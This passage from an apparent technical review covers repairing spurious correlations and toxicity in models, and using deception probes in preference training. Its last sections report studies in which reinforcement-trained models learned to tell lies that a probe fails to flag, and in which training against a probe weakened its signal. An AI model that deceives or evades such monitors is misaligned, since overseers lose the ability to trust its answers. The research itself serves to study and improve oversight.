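where p_weak and p_main are the probabilities that the two models give to the correct answer, and γ sets the strength of the repair. With γ = 2, an example that the weak model answers correctly with 90% confidence has a weight of 0.01. If the weak model gives the correct answer only a 20% chance, the weight is 0.64. The main model therefore gains little from learning the shortcut. As with balanced data, nothing in this loss penalises storing information about it.

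Mendelson and Belinkov tested the models on misleading sentence pairs, in which the second sentence is a word sequence from the first but does not follow from it. An ordinary BERT model got 6.5% of these right, and the best repaired model got 57.6%. They also trained new linear probes to detect whether a pair had this kind of overlap, and probe accuracy rose from 91.3% to 95.1%. Accuracy varied between training runs, so clearer evidence comes from how far a probe can compress the labels, which rose from 3.2 to 4.7 (1 means no compression). Increasing γ also made the overlap easier to extract.

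In six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, repairs that worked better tended to make the shortcut easier to extract, although each comparison covered only six to eight models. On one dataset, two methods improved the answers while making overlap harder to extract. *Feature-Level Debiased Natural Language Understanding* (2022) also found that most repairs made the shortcut easier to extract, but its own method made it harder. One plausible explanation for the increase is that a model has to recognise overlapping pairs to treat them differently. Mendelson and Belinkov note that the extra information is not necessarily harmful.

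Newly trained probes were the right test for demographic attributes because the failure was that the model stored the information at all. To test whether a classifier ignores the background, developers have to change the background and check whether the classifier's answer changes. Stored information about the background still affects how long the repair lasts, because later training on unbalanced data can teach the last layer to use it again.

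### When nobody has labelled the groups

Balancing groups requires knowing which group each training example belongs to, and there is no general way to infer this without extra information or assumptions. If every waterbird in the training set appeared on water and every landbird on land, the labels would fit "classify the bird" and "classify the background" equally well. Methods that work without group labels therefore have to assume something about what spurious features look like.

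Some methods rely on the common assumption that networks learn shortcuts first. They train a network briefly, treat the examples it gets wrong as members of the rare groups, and give those examples more weight in a second round. Li and colleagues found that on UrbanCars the result depended on the length of the first round. After one pass through the data, the network relied mostly on the background, so the second round reduced errors from misleading backgrounds but increased those from misleading objects. After two passes, the effect was reversed.

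In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) assume instead that spurious features are the ones that vary most. Training usually penalises large weights, and a feature that varies widely needs only a small weight to affect the answer, so the penalty favours it. Whitening removes this advantage by rescaling the activations to vary equally in all directions before the last layer is fitted. It raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points without group labels, but made no significant difference on MultiNLI. The spurious features in MultiNLI are negation words, which may not be among the features that vary most and which a model sometimes needs to answer correctly.

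Alavi used AI models to look for shortcuts by comparing images that a classifier got wrong, or nearly got wrong, with those it got right most confidently. The method turns the differences into hypotheses, for example that the background matters, and tests them by editing images and measuring how much the classifier's score changes. It then retrains the classifier on the edited images. The method correctly identified the background on Waterbirds, both shortcuts on UrbanCars, and gender on CelebA.

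Repair was harder than detection. When the method could use the exact background swaps available for Waterbirds, it reached 93.5% worst-group accuracy, slightly better than last-layer retraining with group labels. With AI-generated edits, it reached only 80.0%. In tests on several datasets, 14% to 43% of the edits that passed an automatic check had actually changed the type of background. Edits that change too much are also harmful. When Alavi randomised only the backgrounds in the watermarked version of Waterbirds and swapped the wrong type of bird into 5% of the training images, worst-group accuracy fell from 93.4% to 63.4%.

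On CelebA, the method did no better than standard training. In one run, a quality check rejected the edit that changed gender directly, and in the other two, no edits survived. The method had identified the shortcut but therefore had no suitable images for removing it.

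## Toxicity in language models

Researchers built CivilComments, the dataset discussed in the last section, to train classifiers that recognise toxic comments on the web. Language models learn from web text and sometimes write toxic comments too, so developers have used the same kind of classifier to stop them. Much of this research relies on Perspective API, a service from Google's Jigsaw unit. The service counts text as toxic if it is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to drive someone out of a discussion. Its score runs from 0 to 1 and estimates how likely a reader is to call the text toxic, not how severe the toxicity is.

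Most of the results below rely on Perspective API, a classifier that Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) describe in *Bye Bye Perspective API* as the de facto standard for measuring toxicity. The service will shut down on December 31, 2026, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and researchers will then be unable to score new models with it.

### Three repairs with an outside classifier

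In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) tested three repairs on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on C4, a large collection of web pages.

The first repair was to remove every document that Perspective API scored above a threshold from the training data and train a new model on the rest. Thresholds of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05 left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents.

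The second was a filter at run time. The model wrote up to four continuations of each prompt, and a classifier based on BERT scored them for toxicity. The system returned the first one that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. Welbl and colleagues used a separate classifier for filtering so that they would not measure the result with the same one.

The third method, steering, used a linear probe to score the model's activations for toxicity and shifted them at each token to lower the score. It also kept the model's predictions close to the original ones, much as a KL penalty does in training.

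They tested the repairs on RealToxicityPrompts, a set of 100,000 sentence openings from the web. The model wrote 25 continuations of 20 tokens each for every opening. The main measure was the share of openings for which at least one continuation scored above 0.5 for toxicity. This test is demanding because if each continuation independently had a 3% chance of being toxic, 53% of openings would count as failures.

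| Repair | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training-data filter at 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Run-time filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Steering | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| All three | 0.08 | 0.01 |

The best earlier method had scored 0.49 on toxic prompts and 0.17 on non-toxic ones, so the combination lowered these rates 6-fold and 17-fold.

### What the remaining alarms were

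Scores this low could mean that the model has stopped writing toxic text, or only that it has stopped writing text that the classifier flags. Welbl and colleagues therefore asked people to rate 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three raters per text. They included extra high-scoring texts and corrected the averages for this. The average human rating fell along with the average classifier score. Since the human ratings were not used in the repairs, this is good evidence that much of the toxic behaviour had gone.

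However, the classifier's high scores had become much less reliable. People judged far fewer of the continuations scoring above 0.75 to be toxic than the scores implied, and the gap grew with stronger repairs. After the strongest repairs, most of these continuations were false positives. For the model trained on the most heavily filtered data, 30.2% of the continuations scoring above 0.5 contained the word "gay".

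As toxic texts become rarer, false positives make up a larger share of the texts a toxicity classifier flags, even if the classifier has not changed. Classifiers also tend to flag harmless sentences that contain words for minority groups, because those words are unusually common in the toxic comments in their training data.

A developer who lowers the score past this point may mostly be removing harmless sentences. Welbl and colleagues doubted that further reductions would make the text less toxic to human readers.

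### Losses on text about and by minority groups

A training-data filter with the same bias removes harmless documents about minority groups, so the model learns from fewer of them. Welbl and colleagues measured the effect using the model's loss, which rises as its predictions of a text get worse. Filtering at a threshold of 0.05 made the model about as good overall as an unfiltered one a third of its size. Its loss rose by 7% on the least toxic documents and by 34% on the most toxic ones.

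Filtering raised the model's loss more on some harmless text than on the rest. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about female and male actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but filtering raised the loss more for the female actors. Sentences about Hispanic Americans originally had the lowest loss of any ethnic group, 3.46 compared with 3.68 for European Americans, but filtering raised their loss the most. Filtering therefore introduced these biases rather than amplifying existing ones.

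The original model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in the English typical of white Americans (4.77), and the filter widened this gap by raising the loss on African-American English more. Only 0.07% of the C4 documents are in African-American English.

The classifier's bias also distorted the measurement of the repair. When Welbl and colleagues used the tweets as prompts, the filtered model produced at least one high-scoring continuation for 22% of prompts in African-American English and 14% of the others. But human raters gave average toxicity ratings of 0.02 and 0.04, too close to distinguish with 100 texts per dialect.

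The run-time filter looked much fairer by this measure, because it raised the loss by a similar small amount, 0.09 to 0.13, for every group. But Welbl and colleagues proved that loss can miss even extreme bias in such a filter. Suppose that the filter accepts text x with probability a(x), which is never below ε. The model with the filter then writes x with probability

p(x) × a(x) / Z

where p(x) is the original probability and Z is the share of all texts that the filter accepts. Since Z is at most 1, the new probability is at least ε × p(x). For a text of n tokens, the loss per token therefore rises by at most −log(ε) / n.

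A filter that rejected 99% of texts about actresses would have ε = 0.01. On a text of 100 tokens, the loss would rise by no more than 0.046, or little more than 1%, even though the system would almost never write about actresses. A small difference in loss between groups therefore does not rule out bias, although a large one is evidence of it.

In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) still list these side effects, the suppression of dialect and of legitimate speech about identity, as an open problem. They expect it to be worse in languages with little training data, where classifiers are less accurate and researchers have fewer human ratings to check them against.

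### What preference training leaves in the network

Human ratings can establish that a model writes less toxic text, but not whether it has lost the ability to write it. Several groups have looked inside models after direct preference optimisation (DPO), one of the methods that train on pairs of responses without a reward model. For each prompt it uses a preferred response A and a rejected response B, and minimises

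loss = −log σ( β × [ log(π(A) / π_ref(A)) − log(π(B) / π_ref(B)) ] )

Here π is the probability that the model gives a response, π_ref is the probability under a copy frozen before training, and σ is the logistic function. The loss falls as the model raises the probability of A relative to B, compared with the frozen copy. As in reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, β controls how far the model moves from its starting point.

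Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, studied a version of OpenAI's GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Each of its 24 layers contains 4,096 artificial neurons, which together add the following to the activations x:

f(k₁·x) × v₁ + f(k₂·x) × v₂ + …

The weights kᵢ determine, through a fixed function f, how strongly neuron i fires, and the weights vᵢ determine what it adds to the model's activations. Lee and colleagues trained a probe that recognised toxic comments with 94% accuracy, then looked for neurons whose vᵢ pointed in the same direction as the probe. Some of these neurons made swear words more likely, and others insults such as "idiots". Subtracting one neuron's vᵢ from the last layer's activations lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke very toxic text.

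DPO lowered the score further, to 0.208, but barely changed the toxic neurons. Every set of weights in the trained model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with the original, where 1 means the same direction. The toxic neurons fired less because their input had changed. Many neurons in earlier layers each shifted the activations slightly, and together these shifts moved the activations out of the range in which the toxic neurons fire strongly.

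Lee and colleagues confirmed this by making a small change to the trained model's weights, without further training. Toxicity returned to 0.458, slightly above its original level, and the model predicted ordinary text as well as before. DPO had therefore suppressed the behaviour without removing it. They suspect this happens because DPO pushes the model to stay close to the original, and the easiest way to do so is through many small changes that avoid the toxic neurons.

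Lee and colleagues attributed the drop in toxicity mainly to weaker activation of toxic neurons. Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, measured how much those neurons contribute. In each of four models before DPO, they selected the 256 neurons most closely aligned with a toxicity probe. They set these neurons' activations to their average values after DPO and left the rest of the network unchanged. In GPT-2, this lowered toxicity from 0.545 to 0.465, which is 24% of the reduction that DPO achieved.

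| Model | Toxicity before DPO | Toxicity after DPO | Share due to the 256 neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (355 million) | 0.545 | 0.210 | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 (2 billion) | 0.488 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral (7 billion) | 0.507 | 0.191 | 16.5% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 0.496 | 0.241 | 3.1% |

The rest of the effect came from small shifts throughout the network. A neuron can make text less toxic by adding less in the probe's direction or more in the opposite direction. After DPO, 52% to 58% of neurons changed in one of these ways, and the others changed in ways that slightly increased toxicity. When Yang and colleagues copied only the changes that reduced toxicity into the original models, toxicity fell to between 0.138 and 0.278, close to DPO's results or better. They also imitated DPO without training by changing the activations of 55% of the neurons by about 1% each. This matched or beat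 DPO's toxicity scores in all four models, although the text overlapped slightly less with real Wikipedia continuations.

Yang and colleagues conclude that DPO leaves harmful abilities "thinly masked". Their measurements fit that view, but small changes are not necessarily easy to undo, and the direct evidence of reversal comes from Lee and colleagues' work on GPT-2. As with backdoors, how easily the behaviour returns is a better test than whether the toxic neurons survive. Their survival is not a failure in itself, just as it was no failure that the repaired bird classifiers still represented the background.

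### A repair that resists retraining

Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, used that test on a method called REPO. Like DPO, REPO learns from pairs of toxic and harmless continuations. It attaches a small detector to the last layer's activations and trains it to distinguish toxic from harmless continuations, token by token. At the same time, gradient reversal, the technique from the experiments on tweets, trains the language model to make the detector fail. A KL penalty keeps the model's predictions on the harmless continuations close to those of the original model.

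The researchers then retrained each repaired model on ten of the toxic examples. The table gives average Perspective API scores on RealToxicityPrompts.

| Model and repair | Before repair | After repair | After retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, DPO | 0.513 | 0.224 | 0.357 |
| GPT-2, REPO | 0.513 | 0.206 | 0.294 |
| Gemma (2 billion), DPO | 0.486 | 0.244 | 0.304 |
| Gemma (2 billion), REPO | 0.486 | 0.215 | 0.257 |

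Less of the toxicity came back after REPO than after DPO, and retraining REPO models on 1,000 harmless examples brought back almost none. But ten examples undid between a sixth and a third of REPO's improvement, so REPO still seems to suppress some of the toxicity rather than remove it.

In the experiments on tweets, the encoder could evade its adversary by moving the information about race without changing the emoji prediction. REPO's detector works on the activations from which the model directly computes the probabilities of the next token. If those activations were identical after a toxic and a harmless continuation, the model would predict the same next words. Changing them so that even a perfect detector could not find toxicity would therefore also change the text.

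Changing activations is not enough on its own. Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues also tested an older method that disrupts the activations associated with harmful text. It lowered GPT-2's toxicity score from 0.513 to 0.332, but retraining on ten toxic examples raised the score to 0.678. All these results come from Perspective API scores without human ratings, so some of the remaining toxicity may be false positives like those Welbl and colleagues found.

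### Toxic text in the training data

If preference training mostly covers up what a model learned earlier, it seems better to keep toxic text out of the training data. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) tested this on models with 1.5 billion parameters. Removing documents with toxicity scores above 0.3 left 61% of the data. The resulting model wrote less toxic text, but it was also worse at recognising toxicity after fine-tuning for that task, and its average score on question-answering tests fell by 2.7%.

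The smaller amount of data does not seem to explain the lower test scores, because when Longpre and colleagues filtered out low-quality text instead, most scores improved even though the model also had less data. The models that recognised toxicity best were trained with a reverse filter, which removed the least toxic documents. Welbl and colleagues had found a smaller effect of the same kind. A toxicity probe trained on their most heavily filtered model scored 0.73 on F1, a measure that accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, compared with 0.78 for a probe trained on the unfiltered model.

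These results raised the possibility that filtering makes later repairs harder. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this by adding toxic text on purpose. They trained 1-billion-parameter models on C4 mixed with posts from 4chan, an online forum known for abuse, varying the share of 4chan text from 0% to 25%. The amount of C4 stayed the same, so adding toxic text did not reduce the clean data. They trained two models for each mixture.

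Probes detected toxicity slightly better in models trained on more toxic data. Adding 25% toxic data raised the probes' accuracy by about one percentage point on average, and more parts of the network reached high accuracy. This made steering more effective, because it is applied to the 30 parts with the most accurate probes. The table compares models trained with and without toxic data. Toxicity is scored from 0 to 100, and the last column shows the loss on ordinary web text.

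| Training data and repair | Toxicity, ToxiGen prompts | Toxicity, RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, no repair | 41.40 | 31.15 | 2.60 |
| 10% toxic, no repair | 49.50 | 46.08 | 2.62 |
| Clean, medium steering | 28.31 | 20.41 | 2.72 |
| 10% toxic, weak steering | 16.25 | 20.09 | 2.65 |
| Clean, DPO | 38.86 | 29.67 | 2.71 |
| 10% toxic, DPO | 27.45 | 13.02 | 2.73 |

Before any repair, the model trained on toxic data was clearly more toxic than the clean model. After weak steering, it was less toxic than the clean model was after medium steering, and it also predicted ordinary text better. DPO also worked better on it than on the clean model. Toxicity after steering was lowest when about 10% of the training data was toxic, and rose again above that share. Strong steering cut the model's toxicity on ToxiGen to 2.63, but made it worse at predicting text, raising the loss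 to 3.23.

Li and colleagues explain the result by how crowded a network's activations are. A network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions have to overlap. They define the entanglement of a concept as the largest overlap between its direction and that of any other concept:

entanglement of concept i = the maximum over all j ≠ i of |vᵢ·vⱼ|

where every v has length 1. If N concepts share M dimensions, the most entangled concept has a value of at least √((N − M) / ((N − 1) × M)). With 12 concepts in 4 dimensions, this is 0.43. Li and colleagues trained tiny networks of this size on artificial sequences and made some patterns rarer than others. The rare patterns had more entangled directions, and adding examples of them reduced the entanglement.

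Overlap matters because steering moves the activations along the toxicity direction. If another concept's direction overlaps with it by 0.8, moving the activations one unit away from toxicity also moves them 0.8 units away from the other concept. With an overlap of 0.4, the side effect is half as large, so an engineer can steer harder before degrading the model's other abilities.

Filtering toxic documents out of the training data removes text that teaches a model both to write toxic text and to distinguish it from other text. Probes, steering and preference training all benefit from a clear distinction, so a developer who plans to repair the model afterwards may do better to leave some toxic text in. If the developer releases the model without a repair, or if users can easily undo the repair, leaving that text in just makes the released model more toxic. It is also unclear whether 10% would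 be a good share of toxic text for much larger models.

Filtering looks better when researchers evaluate a model before any repair. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) studied small models trained on a dataset in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing these sentences significantly reduced social bias and slightly harmed performance. Removing the same number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but reduced bias less, so the benefit did not come merely from having less data.

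Developers can also rewrite toxic passages instead of deleting them. In the same small models, rewriting slightly improved performance but reduced bias surprisingly little, perhaps because the rewritten sentences carried the biases of the model that wrote them. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) reports a larger benefit for toxicity itself. Training the largest GPT-2 model on a rewritten collection lowered its probability of producing toxic text from 0.42 to 0.18. Rewriting keeps the rest of each document but removes the toxic examples that made later repairs easier in Li and colleagues' experiments.

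### Preference training with probes

Researchers mostly used the probes described so far to steer or study models. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, used probes to train a model. They chose toxicity as a convenient test before trying failures such as deception, which the text may not reveal. They did not expect probes to work better than a text classifier in this test, because toxicity is easy to recognise in text.

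Wehner and Fritz prompted a 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, which had not yet had safety training, to reply to toxic comments from CivilComments. They labelled the replies with a text classifier, then trained linear probes to predict those labels from the model's activations, averaged over each reply. They trained each probe on 500 replies.

To produce training data for the repair, the model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. In the first version, one probe scored all five replies, and DPO used the lowest-scoring reply as the preferred response and the highest-scoring reply as the rejected one. A second version averaged the scores of ten probes, and a third used the text classifier directly. Before training, 23% of the model's replies were toxic.

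| Source of the preferences | Toxicity rate after training | AUROC of held-out probes | AUROC of retrained probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 0.11 | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| One probe | 0.14 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| Ten probes | 0.15 | 0.994 | 0.992 |

All three versions appeared to reduce toxicity, and toxicity was easier to detect after training on probes than after training on the text classifier. Wehner and Fritz had expected the opposite if the model was learning to evade its probes. Even the single probe used to choose the preferences still had an AUROC of 0.977 after training.

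These figures come from one training run per version and 100 test prompts. The difference between 0.11 and 0.14 is three replies. If the replies were independent samples, the standard error of that difference would be almost 0.05, so the experiment can't show whether the text classifier or the single probe worked better. The fall from 0.23 to 0.15 is about 1.5 standard errors, so even the benefit of ten probes is uncertain. Comparing the models' replies to the same prompts could make these estimates somewhat more precise but would not show how much the results vary between training runs.

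The same text classifier labelled the data for the probes, determined the preferences used to train one of the three versions, and measured the final toxicity of all three. This gives the version trained directly on the classifier's preferences an advantage. Without human ratings or another classifier, it is unclear how much of the fall to 0.11 comes from less toxic replies and how much from toxic replies that the classifier misses.

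### What a lower AUROC can mean

The AUROC of the retrained probes fell to 0.770 in the version repaired using the text classifier. This could mean that the model represented toxicity less clearly, which would make this repair the most thorough, but several other changes would also lower the AUROC.

The model might still represent toxicity, but in a form that a linear probe can't detect, as happened with gender after linear erasure. Or the repair might have removed the most blatant insults and left borderline replies, which are harder to separate from harmless ones. A less toxic model also provides fewer toxic replies for training and testing a new probe. At a toxicity rate of 0.11, a hundred replies contain about 11 toxic ones, so the AUROC can easily change by chance.

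A high AUROC is also ambiguous, because it may mean that the mechanism for writing insults is intact or only that the model can still recognise an insult. It is an advantage for someone who wants to monitor the model later. Wehner and Fritz acknowledge that they can't tell whether training on probes removed the toxic behaviour at its source or left it in place, hidden by harmless replies.

They suggest that preference training preserves the signal because the model has to distinguish preferred from rejected replies. A simpler explanation is that the probes kept working because they took no part in the training itself. They scored the five replies once, beforehand, and DPO then used only the text of the chosen pairs. The loss depends on the probabilities of those texts and includes no probe score, so the model could not lower it by changing its activations while writing the same replies. The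 probes only labelled the data, like the background labels that helped to balance the bird images. This does not explain why the signal weakened more with the text classifier, which used the same loss with different pairs, but with one run per version we can't tell whether that difference is real.

### Sending gradients through the probe

In a second experiment, Wehner and Fritz put the probe into the loss. They fine-tuned the same model to predict 10,000 comments from CivilComments. A developer might want to do this to teach a model the content of an unfiltered website without its tone. The loss was

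loss = prediction loss + λ × p(h)

where h is the average of the activations in a training batch, p(h) is the probability of toxicity that the probe assigns to it, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The probe's own weights w stayed fixed, but the gradient passed through them to the language model. For a linear probe with a logistic output, the gradient of the penalty is

λ × p × (1 − p) × w

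Each training step therefore pushes the activations directly against w, but the prediction loss still rewards the model for predicting toxic comments accurately. The two goals conflict unless the model can lower the probe's score by shifting its activations without changing its text.

Suppose the weighted sum inside the probe is 2 for toxic text and −2 for harmless text, and the probe flags any text with a sum above 0. If training lowers every sum by 3, the values become −1 and −5, and the probe no longer flags the toxic text. The toxic text still scores higher than the harmless text, so the AUROC remains 1, and an engineer could restore the detector by lowering its threshold. Wehner and Fritz believe that something like this happened in their model.

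Fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 0.22 to 0.38 without the penalty and to 0.35 with it, using either one probe or ten. The difference is again three replies in 100. When the penalty used one probe, that probe's AUROC was 0.942, compared with 0.974 for training probes without the penalty. Newly trained probes reached 0.973, so the information was about as easy to find as before.

A stronger penalty did not clearly help. In a separate comparison with ten probes, Wehner and Fritz raised the penalty weight λ from 1 to 10, 100 and 1,000. When training used the probes one after another, the toxicity rates were 0.37, 0.36, 0.32 and 0.34, compared with 0.40 without a penalty. When training averaged the probes' scores, the rates were 0.36, 0.42, 0.39 and 0.38. All of these models were more toxic than the original model, which had not been trained on the comments.

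## Deception probes used in training

Deception is harder to detect in a model's text than toxicity is. A false answer about a company's problems can read just like a true one, so a rater who lacks the facts may prefer it, and preference training then rewards the lie. A probe might help, because a model that has been given the facts often has different activations when it gives a false answer than when it gives a true one.

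### How well deception probes work

The accuracy of deception probes depends heavily on the type of deception. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a 9-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 2 to test a common method for training such probes. The model processes the same factual statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be deceptive, and the probe learns to tell the two apart.

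On ten datasets of honest and deceptive answers, this probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. It reached 0.984 where the prompt openly told the model to lie, but only 0.374 on a benchmark that puts the model under pressure to lie. A value below 0.5 means that the probe tended to rate honest answers as more deceptive than lies. In one case, it flagged a truthful answer about a faulty aircraft that the model gave while playing a Boeing spokesperson. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe responds to answers that depart from the assigned role, whether or not they are true. The probe also flagged harmless fiction.

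The instructions used to build a probe explained 71% of the variation in performance among 2,000 probes. With the best instructions for each dataset, the average AUROC rose to 0.797, but Natarajan and colleagues chose those instructions using the same data they tested the probes on. Probes trained directly on examples from each dataset scored at least 0.993 on nine of the ten. The activations therefore contain the information needed to detect these lies, but a probe trained on one type of lie often misses another.

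*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports the same pattern in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Probes trained on other kinds of falsehood missed lies told to agree with the user, while a probe trained on all the kinds did well on each. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), which tested eight earlier probes on role-played answers, likewise suggests that the biggest difference between them is their training data. The near-perfect probe for sleeper agents had an easier task because someone had deliberately planted that behaviour.

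### A labelling rule that rewards undetected lies

A developer who has labelled lies from the training task itself can expect a very accurate probe. Cundy and Gleave (2025) started from this favourable case in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* and asked whether a model trained with such a probe becomes honest or learns to evade it.

The dataset contains 65,000 examples written by other AI models. Each example gives the assistant a role and several facts, followed by a user's question and two answers, one true and one that contradicts the facts. In one example, an entertainment app has recommended unsuitable content to children, and the chief financial officer asks whether anything unusual has happened. The true answer describes the incident and the false one denies it.

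Cundy and Gleave trained the probe on 5% of these pairs. It is a logistic regression on the activations of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model at the last token of the answer, and its AUROC was 0.993. The researchers kept another 5% of the pairs for testing and used the remaining 58,500 for preference training.

The labels imitate a company with two kinds of rater. Cheap raters can't recognise a lie and like it better than the truth. Expensive raters recognise lies and reject them, but the company can afford to send them only the answers that the probe flags. This gives three rewards:

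undetected lie = 2, truth = 1, detected lie = −1

A simulated rater then picks one answer from each pair, using the same logistic formula that reward models use. An undetected lie scores 1 higher than the truth, so the rater prefers it in σ(1) = 73% of cases. A detected lie scores 2 lower, so the rater prefers it in σ(−2) = 12% of cases. The paper reports 5%, which would require a gap of 3. FAR.AI, the research nonprofit where Cundy and Gleave work, states in its summary *Avoiding AI Deception* that raters preferred the truth to a detected lie 88% of the time, which matches the formula.

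The rule is designed to leave the model a reason to lie. A model that could always evade the probe would receive the most reward by lying in every answer.

### Fixed pairs and the model's own answers

Cundy and Gleave compared two training methods. The first was DPO on the fixed pairs, in which the model never writes its own answers.

The second method was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning. It needs a reward model, which Cundy and Gleave trained on the same labelled pairs. For each prompt, the language model wrote eight answers, the reward model scored them, and training made the answers that scored above the group's average more probable. A KL penalty discouraged the language model from drifting away from a reference model, which was a version of Llama fine-tuned on the preferred answers.

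Under either method, the probe affects training only through the labels. With GRPO, the reward model has to use those labels to learn which lies the probe flags.

After training, GPT-4o judged whether each new answer was deceptive. It took no part in the labelling, so its judgements don't depend on the probe, and they agreed with human judgements in 91% of cases. The table shows results for three trained models on 100 test prompts each. The third column, calculated from the formula above, gives the share of training pairs in which the simulated rater preferred the lie.

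| Method | True-positive rate of the probe | Pairs in which the lie won | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 15% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 38% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 23% | 15% |

Before this training, Llama lied on about 22% of the test prompts, mostly those in which someone was forcing the assistant to lie or the lie was trivial. Two of the three trained models were therefore more honest than the original, even though their labels rewarded undetected lies. The gap between 8% and 15% is only seven answers, too few to show that either of these two models is more honest than the other.

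The 93% result is striking because raters had preferred the truth in most of that model's training pairs, so the model can't have been copying the majority. Across many runs, GRPO produced models that lied in more than 85% of answers when the probe detected fewer than about 70% of lies, and in fewer than 25% of answers when it detected more than 80% of lies. With DPO, the lying rate rose gradually as the probe became less sensitive and never exceeded 65%.

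Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. In GRPO, the model generates eight answers to the same prompt and each gets a score, so the model can learn which kinds of lie earn a high reward. In DPO, each prompt comes with one lie, written in advance by another model, and the training signal is only whether that lie was preferred. The model can learn that lies are preferred more often when the probe is weak, but it has little chance to learn what the successful lies have in common. Wehner and Fritz also used DPO, on pairs chosen by a probe, and saw no clear evasion either.

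### What a lie earns

The rewards show how much the lying model must have learned. Suppose a model lies without any idea of which lies the probe will catch. If the probe catches a share t of lies, the average reward of a lie is

2 × (1 − t) − 1 × t = 2 − 3t

A truthful answer always earns a reward of 1, and a lie earns 2 − 3t on average, so honesty earns the higher reward whenever t is above one third. When t is 57%, a lie chosen at random earns 0.29 on average, so a model that couldn't tell which lies would earn more should have learned to be honest.

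A model gains by lying only if the probe misses more than two thirds of its lies. The probe missed just 43% of the lies in the dataset, so a model that gained by lying must have favoured lies that the probe misses. The probe scores confirm this, since almost all of this model's answers scored below the labelling threshold. The probe's true-positive rate had been measured on lies from other sources, so it was no longer useful for predicting how many of this model's lies the probe would catch.

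Even with a probe that catches 95% of lies, the undetected 5% would still receive the highest reward. Cundy and Gleave think models don't learn to exploit this mainly because there are too few examples. With a probe that catches 57% of lies, the training pairs contain about 25,000 undetected lies, enough for a reward model to learn what they look like. With a 95% probe, they contain about 2,900.

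To test this, the researchers trained a second reward model to predict the three reward values directly, which is easier than inferring them from wins and losses. It recognised about 55% of undetected lies when the probe's true-positive rate was 70%, and about 35% when the rate was 88%. Language models trained with this better reward model also kept lying at true-positive rates where the ordinary reward model had produced honest models. Training with a more capable reward model may therefore require a more sensitive probe.

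But the shortage doesn't seem to explain everything. Between those same two true-positive rates, the share of answers that were lies fell from about 90% to 25%, while the reward model changed much less. This may be partly because training exaggerates small differences in reward, by an amount that depends on the KL penalty.

### The KL penalty

Raising the weight β of the KL penalty from 0 to 0.5 cut the share of lies from as much as 95% to as little as 25% when the probe caught about 68% of lies. When β was below 0.05, about 90% of answers were undetected lies, and at the lowest values the answers also became repetitive and formulaic.

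The KL penalty formula in the first section suggests why, since it implies that training multiplies the odds of a lie by exp(d / β), where d is how much more reward a lie earns than the truth. Suppose the reference model lies 20% of the time, so the odds of a lie are 1 to 4, and lying now earns 0.3 more than the truth.

| β | Odds of a lie multiplied by | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 403 | 99% |
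| 0.1 | 20 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 31% |

If lying instead received 0.3 less reward, only about 1% of answers would be lies at β = 0.1, the study's default. A small change in the reward for lying can switch a model from almost always being honest to almost always lying. Real training only approximates this formula, but the calculation roughly matches the pattern that Cundy and Gleave observed.

The penalty mattered much less with a probe that caught 91% of lies, presumably because lying no longer raised the expected reward, so the penalty had little to restrain. It also made no significant difference under DPO, where lying stayed below 10% at every setting tested with a probe of similar sensitivity. In all these cases, the penalty helps only if the reference model is honest, because a strong penalty for moving away from a model that already lies would preserve the lying.

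### Lowering the threshold

Cundy and Gleave used the same probe throughout and varied its true-positive rate only by moving its threshold. Allowing false alarms on 1% of true answers instead of 0.1% raised the true-positive rate from about 68% to 91%, which was enough to turn a mostly deceptive result into a mostly honest one. Developers usually prefer few false alarms because someone has to review each one, but in this experiment keeping false alarms that low made the models deceptive.

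A lower threshold would also have helped after training. For the model that lied in 93% of its answers, scores stayed below the threshold, but many lies still scored much higher than true answers, so a lower threshold could have caught many of them, with more false alarms. The signal had weakened without disappearing, as in Wehner and Fritz's second experiment. Lowering the threshold would have worked less well for the DPO model, since 85% of its answers were true and a low threshold would have flagged many of those too.

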